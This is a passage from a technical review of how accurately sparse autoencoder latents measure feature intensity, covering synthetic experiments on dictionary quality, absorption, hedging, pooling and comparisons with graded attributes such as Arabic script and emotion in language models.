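
The autoencoders also activated mostly the wrong latents. With 5,000 features, a ReLU autoencoder activated about 120 latents per input, and only about 1 percent of them were correct. A TopK autoencoder activated about ten, which was the right number, but only 3 percent of them were correct. Refitting the active latents lowered the correlation further, because it assigned more of the activation to latents that should have been inactive.

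Two details weaken the case against the dictionary. The test with more data used only 100 features, while the experiments with larger dictionaries trained on 5,000 samples. With ten of 5,000 features active in each sample, each feature appears in only about ten samples, so a shortage of data may partly explain the poor directions at that size.

TopK was an exception. With 100 features, its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA scored about 0.87 using those directions on new combinations of features. In the experiment on sample size, TopK's own encoder scored at most about 0.45, even on familiar combinations, and only about half of its active latents were correct. Most of the failure for this autoencoder therefore came from the encoder. The paper's text and figure captions are inconsistent about whether TopK's directions remained good in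 larger dictionaries.

### How the quality of the dictionary settles the dispute

*Beyond SAEs* covers enough cases to show when each explanation holds. It plants features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 60 active per sample, and combines four dictionary sizes with four degrees of imbalance in feature frequency, giving 16 settings. Each autoencoder was trained on a million samples, so when all features were equally common, each appeared in nearly 5,000 samples even with the largest dictionary.

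The paper then froze each trained decoder and used 50 steps of FISTA to compute new values for every input. Unlike refitting, this can also change which latents are active. The results below are for equally common features. The last column gives the fraction of the gap to a perfect correlation that the new values closed.

| Autoencoder | Features | Decoder cosine | Correlation, encoder's values | Correlation, new values | Shortfall removed |
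|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 | 85% |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 | 83% |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 | 26% |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 | 1% |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 | 62% |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 | 15% |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0% |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0% |

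When the directions are nearly right, the encoder causes most of the error and a search removes it, as O'Neill and colleagues would expect. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a search doesn't help if the directions are wrong. The two groups were largely describing opposite ends of this table. A cosine of 0.181 is close to chance, since a random direction in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest of 12,288 others.

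Uneven feature frequencies have a similar effect to a larger dictionary. In the most uneven setting with 3,072 features, the ReLU autoencoder's decoder cosine was only 0.334, and new values raised its correlation from 0.182 to 0.207. The TopK autoencoder did better, with a cosine of 0.755 and an increase in correlation from 0.578 to 0.649.

The encoder may also be one reason the dictionary is bad. The decoder learns from the encoder's values during training, so errors in those values can push it towards wrong directions. *Beyond SAEs* proposes this explanation and tests a training method based on it, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which replaces the encoder with FISTA and refitting from the start of training. ConSDL recovered both the directions and the coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where every autoencoder did badly.

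That result shows that the largest dictionaries could be learned from the available data. It doesn't prove that the encoder caused the failures, because ConSDL also penalises latents that point in similar directions and are active on the same input. Replacing the encoder doesn't guarantee success either, since Barin-Pacela and colleagues' dictionary learning also used FISTA throughout and failed with thousands of features.

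Refitting seems to be one of the steps that matter. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, FISTA alone left 9,767 of 12,288 latents dead, while FISTA with refitting left none dead. This suggests that shrinkage can damage the dictionary during training as well as lower the values that users read afterwards.

With the largest dictionaries, ConSDL took about eight microseconds to compute the values for one token on an Nvidia H100, nearly 60 times as long as the 0.14 microseconds a ReLU encoder took. The difference hardly matters to a user who needs accurate values on a few thousand passages, but it might matter to someone monitoring every token that a deployed model processes.

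### What a correlation of 0.833 means

The ReLU autoencoder with 3,072 features has almost perfect directions, but its correlation of 0.833 is not a fair measure of how well an encoder recovers intensities, because the planted intensities vary little. According to the appendix of *Beyond SAEs*, they follow a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.25. As calculated earlier, an on-off latent scores about 0.97 for this distribution.

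The encoder's score is well below that, so it must make many detection errors or very large errors in value. Its latents could still measure intensity well, since a latent that missed 31 percent of the feature's occurrences at random but gave exact values for the rest would also score 0.833.

Even the improved score of 0.975 is barely above the on-off latent's. Treating it as the score of one typical latent, there are two extreme explanations:

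- The latent gives exact intensities whenever it fires, but misses about 5 percent of occurrences.
- The latent detects every occurrence, but its correlation with intensity on those inputs is only about 0.45.

The first latent would be an excellent measure of strength and the second a weak one. The published correlation can't distinguish them.

Interference can explain why the encoder scores so low. In these data, interference in the dot product with a feature's direction has a standard deviation of about 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the intensities. If the interference is roughly normal, the best possible estimate of intensity from that dot product has a correlation of about 0.85 with the true intensity over all inputs. Adjusting the encoder rows to avoid common sources of interference could raise this to perhaps 0.90. The ReLU and TopK autoencoders scored 0.833 and 0.862, which is already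 close to the limit for a single pass, so longer training would be unlikely to bring them near 0.975.

FISTA's L1 penalty should leave the new values too low, but correlation does not measure this. The increase in correlation from 0.833 to 0.975 therefore comes from handling overlap and selecting latents better, and is not evidence that the search removed shrinkage.

### The missing response curves

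O'Neill and colleagues, Barin-Pacela and colleagues, and *Beyond SAEs* all summarise the recovery of intensities as a correlation averaged over latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiao and Wilson's comparison of 288 trained autoencoders, and the recovery score in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark assess only directions. None of these studies plots latent values against true intensities, although all had the data to do so. They leave open whether an L1 autoencoder's values are too low by a constant amount, and whether a JumpReLU latent gives the full intensity as soon as it passes its threshold.

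A secondary result from Barin-Pacela and colleagues comes closest to testing whether latent values recover intensities. They measured how well a single latent separated examples where one chosen feature was strong (intensity above 0.5) from those where it was weak (below 0.5). That feature was present throughout their test set of new combinations, so a latent that indicated only its presence would do no better than chance. They scored the latents by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen strong example gets a higher value than a randomly chosen weak one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With 100 features, the autoencoders' scores varied between 0.5 and 0.85 and did not improve reliably with more data. FISTA with the true directions scored close to 1.

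This is direct evidence that latents can be poor at ranking the strength of a feature that is present. It comes from one feature and one dividing line, tested on combinations the autoencoder had not seen in training. Like Spearman correlation, AUC depends only on the order of the values, so it can't show the shape of the curve relating latent values to intensity.

The existing experiments would need few changes to produce response curves. Barin-Pacela and colleagues and *Beyond SAEs* both link to their code, and the true intensities in synthetic data are known, so the main addition would be to vary one feature's intensity at a time. A wider spread of intensities would also make the correlations more informative. If the log-normal distribution in *Beyond SAEs* had a standard deviation of 0.75 instead of 0.25, the on-off latent's score would fall from 0.97 to about 0.75, and a correlation of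 0.975 would then be strong evidence that the latents measure intensity.

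## When planted features nest, co-occur or outnumber the latents

Penalties, thresholds and overlapping directions all distort latent values. The way features occur together can distort them too, even if the directions are perpendicular and the penalty is negligible. Text about dogs, for example, is always also about animals. An autoencoder can often reconstruct such data with less error, or with fewer active latents, by using one latent to represent a mixture of features. That latent's value then depends on several intensities. Most of the toy experiments below use perpendicular features, so overlap between directions can't explain the distortion in them.

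### Absorption

Suppose a child feature ("dog") fires only when its parent ("animal") does, and both have intensity 1. Two separate latents would each output 1, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can produce the same vector with a value of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers an L1 penalty and uses one active latent instead of two. Training can therefore lead to absorption, in which the child's latent also includes the parent's direction and the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child is present.

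Nesting can distort latent values even in very simple data. In one example, four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions all have intensity 1. The first fires on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each. An L1 autoencoder with four latents learns all four if they fire independently. If the second feature (the child) fires only when the first (the parent) does, the parent's latent outputs 0.99 when the parent fires alone and 0 when both fire, while the child's latent outputs 1.42. The parent latent's decoder direction is still correct, so its decoder cosine would be perfect. The error occurs because its encoder row now subtracts the child.

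With varying intensities, an encoder of this kind gives

parent latent = max(g_parent − g_child, 0)

child latent = √2 · g_child

The child's latent adds equal amounts of both directions, and the parent's latent adds the rest of the parent direction, so the reconstruction is exact as long as the child is never stronger than the parent. The effect on the parent's response curve depends on how the child's intensity varies. In the table below, the child is present on half of the inputs that contain the parent, and its intensity either equals the parent's or stays at 1.

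| Parent intensity | Value without absorption, or with the child absent | Child present at the same intensity | Average | Child present at 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 |

When the two intensities are equal, absorption halves the slope of the average curve, from 1 to 0.5, although the curves with and without the child are both straight lines. The average looks like a simple scaling error, but doubling the latent's values would make them twice as high as they should be when the child is absent and leave them at zero when it is present. The averages correlate perfectly with intensity, but across individual inputs the correlation is only 0.39 if the five intensities are equally common.

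When the child stays at 1, the average curve has a slope of 1 and is 0.5 too low everywhere, as it would be under L1 shrinkage. Adding 0.5 to every value to correct for this would leave each one wrong by 0.5.

Trained autoencoders also show this second pattern. When the parent's intensity in the four-feature data varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the parent's latent outputs 1.14 at intensity 1 if the child is absent. If the child is present, the latent outputs 0.20 at intensity 1, 0.10 at 0.9 and 0 at 0.75, so its nonzero outputs still rise by 0.1 for each 0.1 of intensity.

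The child's latent can also be misleading. Suppose the child occurs without its parent 5 percent of the time. With a strong enough L1 penalty, the child's latent outputs 1.40 when the parent is present and 0.70 when it is absent, although the child's intensity is 1 in both cases. With a quarter of that penalty, the two values are 1.07 and 0.93, and the parent's latent outputs 0.61 instead of 0.

### Why nested intensities are ambiguous

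Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that an L1 dictionary is never optimal if one latent fires only when another does, unless their directions are identical. The proof allows any non-negative latent values, so a better encoder would not remove the problem. Absorption avoids this nesting by replacing "animal" and "dog" with two alternatives, "animal but not dog" and "dog". *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* concludes that feature hierarchies create minima in the training loss that have the absorption pattern.

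Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about autoencoders that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their values. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, these autoencoders detect both parent and child features if the dictionary is large enough and the limit is right. In autoencoders trained on a text-embedding model, detection of words beginning with "a" worsened as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest ones, so too tight a limit may cause much of the observed absorption.

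Their theorem covers whether a latent fires, and they explain why it can't be extended to the latent's value. If the child never fires without the parent, then for a constant c,

g_parent·a + g_child·b = (g_parent + c·g_child)·a + g_child·(b − c·a)

where a and b are the parent's and child's directions. Both sides describe the same activation with the same two latents active. With the parent at 3, the child at 2 and c at 0.5, the parent's latent outputs 4 instead of 3. Neither the reconstruction error nor the number of active latents reveals the mistake.

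Peng and colleagues consider positive values of c. A negative c gives partial absorption, and is possible as long as the parent's value stays non-negative. An L1 penalty favours negative c because it makes the sum of the latent values smaller. With perpendicular directions and decoder columns of length one, the sum in this example is 5 for the true intensities, 6.2 for c = 0.5 and 4.2 for c = −0.5. A TopK autoencoder does not favour either sign, so its parent latents could be too high or too low. Whatever the sign of c, the child's value stays proportional to its true intensity, and only the parent's is ambiguous.

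### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. An autoencoder with too few latents makes a different error, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. They planted two perpendicular features, both always at intensity 1, and trained an L1 autoencoder with a single latent.

Suppose the latent outputs 1 when the first feature is present and 0 otherwise. To minimise the squared error, it should learn to add to the reconstruction the difference between the average activation with that feature and the average without it. The second feature's share in the latent is therefore its firing rate when the first is present minus its rate when the first is absent.

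| Relationship | Second feature's rate with the first | Rate without the first | Predicted share | What the trained latent contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | Only the first feature |
| Nested | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | About a quarter as much of the second as of the first |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | Some of the second with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
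| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | A negative amount of the second |

In the nested case, the encoder row tilted along with the decoder direction, which raises the predicted share to about 0.24. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the mixture never makes the latent fire more often. Dorrell likewise concludes that an optimal parent latent has to include part of a missing child, even one with a perpendicular direction. In the two correlated cases, adding a second latent solved the problem completely.

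A latent with a quarter share of the second feature outputs roughly

f = 0.97g₁ + 0.24g₂

so its response curve is a set of parallel lines, one for each intensity of the second feature. The first feature at 1 with the second at 4 gives the same value, 1.94, as the first feature at 2 alone. Chanin and colleagues could not observe this directly, since their intensities never varied.

Hedging can leave several peaks in a histogram of latent values. In one example, an autoencoder with shared encoder and decoder weights has only five latents for 20 perpendicular features of fixed intensity. If an unrepresented feature fires whenever either of two represented features does, the latents for those two mix it in. Their histograms then have four peaks each, while the other three latents' histograms have one. The lower peaks come from inputs where the unrepresented feature fires without the latent's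 main feature. Checking for extra peaks doesn't require the true intensities, which makes it attractive for real models, but intensities that vary widely would blur the peaks together.

Hedging and absorption can also cancel each other out, since hedging adds the child feature to the parent latent's encoder row and absorption subtracts it. Matryoshka autoencoders, which use nested dictionaries, are subject to both. Chanin and colleagues planted one parent with three equally common children and varied the weight on the inner dictionary's loss. At a weight of 0.25, the two errors cancelled almost exactly. When the children instead fired on 2, 20 and 50 percent of the parent's occurrences, no single weight cancelled the errors for all three. At the best setting, the parent's latent still showed slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common. An average response curve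 could look accurate here because the errors from different children offset one another.

### Too few active latents

An autoencoder can have a latent for every feature and still mix them. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each fired on 40 percent of inputs, so two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of two active latents learned all five directions. When they lowered that average to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the latents for the other four features each moved towards the first feature, but not towards one another. When the correlation was negative, those latents moved away from the first feature.

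The mechanism resembles hedging. If an input contains two features but only one latent can fire, that latent reduces the reconstruction error by adding some of the feature that usually accompanies its own.

A larger experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 active features. With 11 active latents, the autoencoder learned every feature. With 18, it learned many correctly and mixed others, and with five, every latent was a mixture. At five active latents, the mixed dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true directions, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would select the worse latents.

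Starting with too many active latents is also safer than starting with too few. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered the number from 20 to 11 during training, the autoencoder still learned the right features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. An experimenter who plants the features knows the true average number of active features and can use it. The features in the earlier recipe are also independent, which leaves little correlation for training to exploit.

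### Composed features and the experimenter's basis

A latent can combine two features even when neither is nested in the other. In one experiment, each input contained one feature from the pair x₁ and x₂ and one from the pair y₁ and y₂, with intensities ranging uniformly from 0 to 1. A small network compressed the four features into a plane, giving each pair its own axis and placing its two features at opposite ends. Autoencoders trained on this plane mostly learned the diagonals, such as x₁ + y₁, instead of the planted directions. This happened when the two intensities were always equal and, even more consistently, when they were independent.

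It is debatable whether this is a failure. The autoencoder receives only points in the plane, which form a filled square when the intensities are independent, and nothing in them indicates which axes the experimenter used. The diagonals also have a lower average L1 penalty. For intensities u and v, the penalty is u + v with the planted directions and √2 times the larger of the two with the diagonals. These average 1 and 0.94, so the autoencoder found the better solution to the problem it was given. Its latents are still poor measures of the planted intensities, since the diagonal latent outputs (u + v)/√2, which can be anything from 0.35 to 1.06 when u is 0.5.

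The objection is weaker if many inputs contain just one feature. When three-quarters of them do, the average loss is about 0.63 for the planted directions and 0.77 for the diagonals. More autoencoders then found the planted features, but not reliably, and this time the choice of data doesn't explain the failures.

Peng and colleagues give two conditions under which no dictionary of the same size, other than the planted features, can reconstruct the data exactly with as few active latents. First, every combination of the maximum number of active features must occur, with intensities that vary freely. Second, no small set of feature directions may cancel out. The two-pair data break both conditions, because x₁ and x₂ never occur together and point in opposite directions. Data in which a child's intensity always equals its parent's break the first condition. They contain only "parent alone"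 and "parent with child", so a dictionary with one latent for each case reconstructs them exactly.

### Larger dictionaries may fail differently

Most of these results come from experiments with only a handful of features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, looked for the same effects with 256 features in 64 dimensions. Intensities were uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and the share of features in parent–child pairs ranged from none to all. None of the 200 L1 autoencoders learned the whole dictionary or contained a latent that was clearly a mixture of two features. Another 3,300 runs with a faster training method gave the same result. The typical feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity to it of 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings, and 10 to 28 times as many latents were active as should have been.

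The latents may match the planted features poorly in part because the penalties were very weak. With Plascencia's loss, the strongest penalty would lower an isolated feature's value by only 0.01. But a stronger penalty might not have helped, because the match was already worse at the strongest penalty than at the second strongest. The latents in these autoencoders are too far from any planted feature for their response curves to mean much.

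### Plotting by co-active feature

Plotting the response curve separately for inputs with and without each related feature avoids a misleading average. The dot product of the latent's encoder row with a planted direction is that feature's weight in the latent's pre-activation, so one matrix multiplication gives the weights for every feature and shows which ones to try. In the examples above, the child's weight in the parent's latent is −1 under absorption and about 0.24 under hedging. Ordinary overlap also produces small nonzero weights.

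The following code continues the earlier recipe. It makes feature 1 a child of feature 0, and then plots the parent's curve with the child absent and present:

```python
def nested_intensities(samples):
    g = draw_intensities(samples)
    child = (g[:, 0] > 0) & (torch.rand(samples) < 0.5)
    g[:, 1] = child * g[:, 0]
    return g

# Train on nested_intensities(4096) @ directions, then
# pass the latent whose decoder direction matches feature 0
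def split_curve(latent, grid, samples=2000):
    g = nested_intensities(samples)
    for value in grid:
        g[:, 0] = value
        means = []
        for child_value in (0.0, value):
            g[:, 1] = child_value
            f = encode(g @ directions)[:, latent].detach()
            means.append(f.mean().item())
        print(value, means)
```

Testing a child feature of constant intensity requires using that constant in both the training data and the sweep. The hierarchy in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench would allow the same test on a larger scale.

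| Pattern when the other feature is present | Latent's decoder direction | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The value drops to zero | Correct | Full absorption |
| The value drops by an amount that grows with the other feature's intensity | Correct | Partial absorption |
| The value rises with the other feature's intensity | Tilted towards the other feature | Hedging, or too few active latents, with a positive correlation |
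| The value drops with the other feature's intensity | Tilted away from the other feature | The same, with a negative correlation |

The second and fourth patterns can produce identical curves, so only the decoder direction distinguishes them. TopK autoencoders need one more check because a strong child can push its parent's latent out of the top k even if that latent's encoder row gives the child no weight. The parent's curve then has a zero branch without any absorption. Raising k after training, with the weights unchanged, restores the missing values if competition was the cause.

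## Comparing latents with continuous attributes in real models

In a real language model, an experimenter has to compare latent values with a stand-in for the true intensity, such as the star rating of a review. The resulting curve combines two unknown functions: how the model encodes the attribute, and how the autoencoder reads that encoding. If s is the attribute, then on average

g = h(s)

f = r(g) = r(h(s))

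Planted data isolate r because the experimenter chooses g. In a real model, a bend in the curve could come from either function. Suppose a latent's value is 1, 2 and 3 on texts with scores of 1, 4 and 9. The model might store the square root of the score, which the autoencoder then recovers exactly. Or the model might store the score itself, which the autoencoder then compresses. Both cases produce the same data, but the latent measures intensity perfectly in the first and badly in the second.

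### A reading between the attribute and the latent

The remedy is to take a second measurement from the activation itself. The simplest is the projection, which is computed by subtracting the decoder's offset from the activation and taking the dot product of the result with the latent's decoder direction, scaled to length one. Plotting the projection against the attribute estimates h, and plotting the latent value against the projection estimates r. The averages below, for reviews and a positive-sentiment latent, are invented to illustrate the method.

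| Stars | Projection | Latent value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The latent's value is zero at one and two stars and jumps by 1.2 between three and four. The projection makes the same jump, so the jump comes from the model or from how people award stars, and only the zeros come from the autoencoder. Without the middle column, both might look like faults in the autoencoder. Wherever the latent is active, its value is 0.5 below the projection, and projections of 0.5 or less give zero, which is the pattern an L1 penalty should produce. The latent's correlation is still 0.95 with the stars and 0.99 with the projection, so neither would have revealed the offset.

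The projection differs from the true intensity because it includes interference, and if the decoder direction mixes two features, the projection mixes them too. The latent value comes from the same activation and shares much of that interference, so close agreement between the two doesn't prove that the direction belongs to a single feature. When they disagree, the latent may be more accurate, because an encoder row can subtract features that often interfere.

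A third reading, the pre-activation, helps to explain disagreements. If it differs from the projection, the cause is the encoder row or its bias, as it would be under absorption. If it differs from the latent value, the cause is the threshold or the ranking. The following function returns all three for latent j:

```python
# acts: one row per text, scaled as in the autoencoder's training
# W_dec has unit-length columns
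def three_readings(acts, j):
    centred = acts - b_dec
    projection = centred @ W_dec[:, j]
    preactivation = centred @ W_enc[j] + b_enc[j]
    value = encode(acts)[:, j]
    return projection, preactivation, value
```

A probe can also serve as the intermediate reading. In the review example, it would be a linear regression that predicts star ratings from raw activations, tested on held-out reviews. Because the probe can use any direction in the activations, it estimates how much of the rating a linear function can recover. If the probe predicts stars well and the latent doesn't, the activations contain information about the rating that this latent misses.

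The probe is less useful for judging the shape of the curve. Training pushes its output to be linear in the star rating, so it may add other directions to cancel a bend in the sentiment feature's encoding. The projection can't do this because its direction is fixed.

### Four references and their errors

The attribute itself can come from several sources, each with its own errors.

The experimenter can compute some attributes directly from the input, such as a number in the text, the count of a certain word, or a likelihood ratio for a language. These values contain no human error, but the model may store them on another scale, such as a logarithm. The experimenter can try both scales, but choosing the one that gives a straighter line after seeing the data makes that line weak evidence.

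Human grades, such as star ratings, are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced. The difference between three and four stars may be larger than that between four and five, so a rank correlation or a monotone fit suits such grades better than a straight line. People also grade differently from one another, which lowers the correlation even for a perfect latent. In addition, a star rating describes the reviewer's verdict on the product, which the text may express only faintly.

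Varying only a number in a prompt gives more control. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used templates such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" with different doses. They measured Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. They reported that as the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell. Because only the dose changed within each template, differences in topic or style can't explain the result.

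But danger isn't proportional to dose. Doses of 500 and 1,000 milligrams are both ordinary, while 10,000 is an overdose, so a reading that stays flat and then climbs may be correct. The model could also be responding to large numbers in general, and a second template in which a larger number is harmless would test for that. Sofroniew and colleagues measured linear emotion vectors, which they built by averaging activations over stories, rather than autoencoder latents, but the same prompts would work for a latent.

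The last option is to use a probe's output as the reference, which provides a continuous score for any text. Someone has to fit the probe to other labels first, so its output reflects their errors as well as its own. If a least-squares probe explains 64 percent of the variance in an attribute on new texts, a latent that matched the attribute perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.8 with the probe. A latent could also agree closely with a probe when neither measures the attribute. For example, if enthusiastic reviews tend to be long, both could track length instead of sentiment. Sofroniew and colleagues reduced this risk by finding the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral transcripts and removing them from their vectors.

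These references are not in units of activation length, so they can show whether a latent's value rises with the attribute, but not whether it equals the intensity. Testing whether the value rises linearly with intensity requires the plot of the value against the projection.

### One attribute, many latents

A single latent may cover only part of an attribute's range. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that occupy several dimensions instead of one direction. Autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided points around a circle into arcs, with each latent firing on its own arc.

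If a model stored a number's size along such a curve, one latent might fire for small numbers, another for medium ones and a third for large ones. The middle latent's value would rise and then fall as the number grew, so a straight-line fit to it might show no relationship, even though the three latents together would determine the size well. Experimenters should therefore plot several of the most responsive latents over the attribute's full range before concluding that an autoencoder has lost it.

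A regression on all the latents can recover the attribute in such a case, but its success is only weak evidence about whether any one latent's value can stand for the attribute. Several published comparisons are of this kind.

### From token values to one score per text

A language model produces an activation for every token, while a rating usually describes a whole text. The experimenter has to pool the token values into one score, and the pooling method can change or even reverse a comparison. For example, if a latent's values on two four-token texts are 4, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1, the first text scores higher by the maximum, but the two texts tie by the mean.

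| Pooling method | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4 | 1 |
| Mean of the three largest | 1.33 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Number of active tokens | 1 | 4 |

The maximum ranks the first text far above the second, the sum and mean rank them equally, and the count ranks the second higher. Published work uses several of these methods. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) takes the maximum over the sequence. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) leaves out special tokens and averages the three largest values, because the average is more stable than a single token's value. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sums the values of all tokens.

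Text length affects these methods differently. Repeating a text would roughly double its sum, while a longer text is more likely to contain one extreme value. If angry reviews are longer than calm ones, length alone could produce a correlation with anger under either method. Comparing texts of similar length removes this problem. So does taking the value at one fixed token in prompts with the same ending, as Sofroniew and colleagues did.

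Averaging the activations before they reach the encoder gives yet another result. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1.5, and its feature has intensity 4 on one token and 0 on three others. If the encoder processes each token separately, the latent outputs 4 on the first token. If it processes the averaged activation, the intensity is 1, which is below the threshold, so the latent outputs 0. An autoencoder trained on single tokens is therefore a poor choice for averaged activations.

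### Activation length as a hidden variable

Activations also vary in length. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave SynthSAEBench activations a mean length of 28 and a standard deviation of 5 to match one layer of Pythia-160M. An activation with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to a latent's direction has a projection of 2.3 at length 23, one standard deviation below the mean, and 3.3 at length 33, one standard deviation above it. The second projection is over 40 percent higher even though the activation's direction is the same.

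The projection depends on activation length, which matters if length varies with the attribute. That variation may be part of how the model encodes strength, or it may reflect something else, such as the token's position. To check, the experimenter can plot activation length against the attribute and repeat the analysis with cosine similarity in place of the projection. If the relationship disappears under cosine similarity, alignment with the direction did not account for it.

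Some autoencoders scale activations to the same length before encoding them. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which studies robot-control models, centres each activation and divides it by its length. As with Gao and colleagues' scaling, a latent value then measures the feature's size relative to the activation's length. The projection it is compared with needs the same scaling, because differences in activation length would otherwise add scatter unrelated to the encoder.

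### Selecting a latent on separate data

Real models have no planted directions to match against, so the experimenter usually searches the dictionary for the latent that best fits the attribute. Searching this many latents produces a good fit by chance. By the formula given earlier, the best of 16,384 unrelated latents should have a correlation of about 0.31 with any rating of 200 texts.

Selecting the latent on one half of the texts and scoring it on the other half avoids selection bias, because an unrelated latent's correlation averages zero on the second half. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) splits the data this way for TopK latents. It tries every concept on the training set, assigns each latent the concept it separates best, and reports the score on the test set.

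The experimenter should also choose the layer, the pooling method and the scale on the first half of the data. Related texts must stay in the same half. If ten versions of one template at different intensities are divided between the halves, a latent that responds to something peculiar to that template will pass the test.

### Arabic script and DNA in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in a one-layer transformer. They compared the value of a latent that fires on Arabic script with a score computed from the text, the logarithm of how much more likely a string is in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. They set negative scores to zero and found a correlation of 0.74 across 40 million tokens.

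The correlation of 0.74 includes all the tokens without Arabic script, so a latent that is only ever on or off could match it. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, and Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic script accounts for 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fires. For two rare yes-or-no variables, the correlation is roughly the square root of precision times recall. If every Arabic token had the same score, an on-off latent with a precision of 0.81 would reach 0.74 by firing on about two-thirds of them.

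The analysis by activation level is more informative. Arabic script makes up 25 percent of tokens when the latent is barely active and 98 percent when its value exceeds 5, so a high value is much better evidence of Arabic script than a low one. This isn't quite the same as measuring strength, because a token is either in Arabic script or it isn't. The rising percentage shows that the value tracks the certainty that a token is in Arabic script. Many attributes that people want to measure, such as anger, vary in degree as well as in certainty, and a latent could track the certainty alone.

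The likelihood score is an imperfect reference. Some Arabic characters take up two tokens, and the latent typically fires only on the second, while other latents cover some of the gaps. Bricken and colleagues also found a similar latent in a second transformer trained from a different random seed, and the two latents had a correlation of 0.91. If they shared only their relationship to the score, and the second latent tracked it as well as the first, their correlation would be only about 0.55. They must share something that the score misses, which could be real differences in intensity or a common tendency such as firing on the last token of a character.

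For a DNA latent, the likelihood scores fell into two clusters, so Bricken and colleagues converted them to binary labels. The resulting correlation of 0.8 therefore measures how well the latent detects DNA.

### Graded emotion

Emotion offers a better test because people can rate its intensity, but few studies directly compare a single latent's value with a graded attribute.

The closest comparison is by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*. They studied twelve symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt and grandiosity, in twelve language models. Unlike the usual sparse autoencoder, theirs takes the average activation of a whole sentence as input and is trained partly on yes-or-no labels that tie each of the first twelve latents to one symptom.

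They then asked GPT-4.1 to write sentences expressing each symptom at no, low or high intensity. They kept a sentence only if separate labels from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both matched the intended level. Latent values correlated with these levels, although the training used no intensity labels. Lee and colleagues conclude that the values represent the intensity expressed in the text.

Three features of the design make that conclusion less secure:

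- If the three levels were equally common in the correlation, a latent that only separated "none" from the other two would score 0.87, with the levels counted as 0, 1 and 2. The difference between low and high is the real test of intensity.
- Dropping every sentence on which the labels disagreed removes the borderline cases, which makes the levels easier to tell apart than they would be in ordinary text.
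- The number that sets each symptom latent's value is also the classifier's log-odds that the symptom is present. A strongly worded sentence is easier to classify, so the value could rise because the classifier is more certain.

A latent from an ordinary autoencoder has no classifier attached. This avoids the last problem, but no latent is then guaranteed to correspond to guilt.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, used far more data and finer ratings. They took human ratings of valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how agitated or calm it is) for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. They ran the words through Gemma and Llama models with existing autoencoders and trained boosted decision trees to predict the ratings from latent values. They repeated this with 10 random seeds, several layers and several dictionary sizes,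 testing each time on words outside the training set.

Valence was easier to predict than arousal, and predictions were better within one language than from one language to the other. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the ratings, the correlation stayed at or below 0.01 in 95 percent of cases. Latents that fired on emotion words in both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the entire dictionary did, and latents outside both emotion sets did significantly worse.

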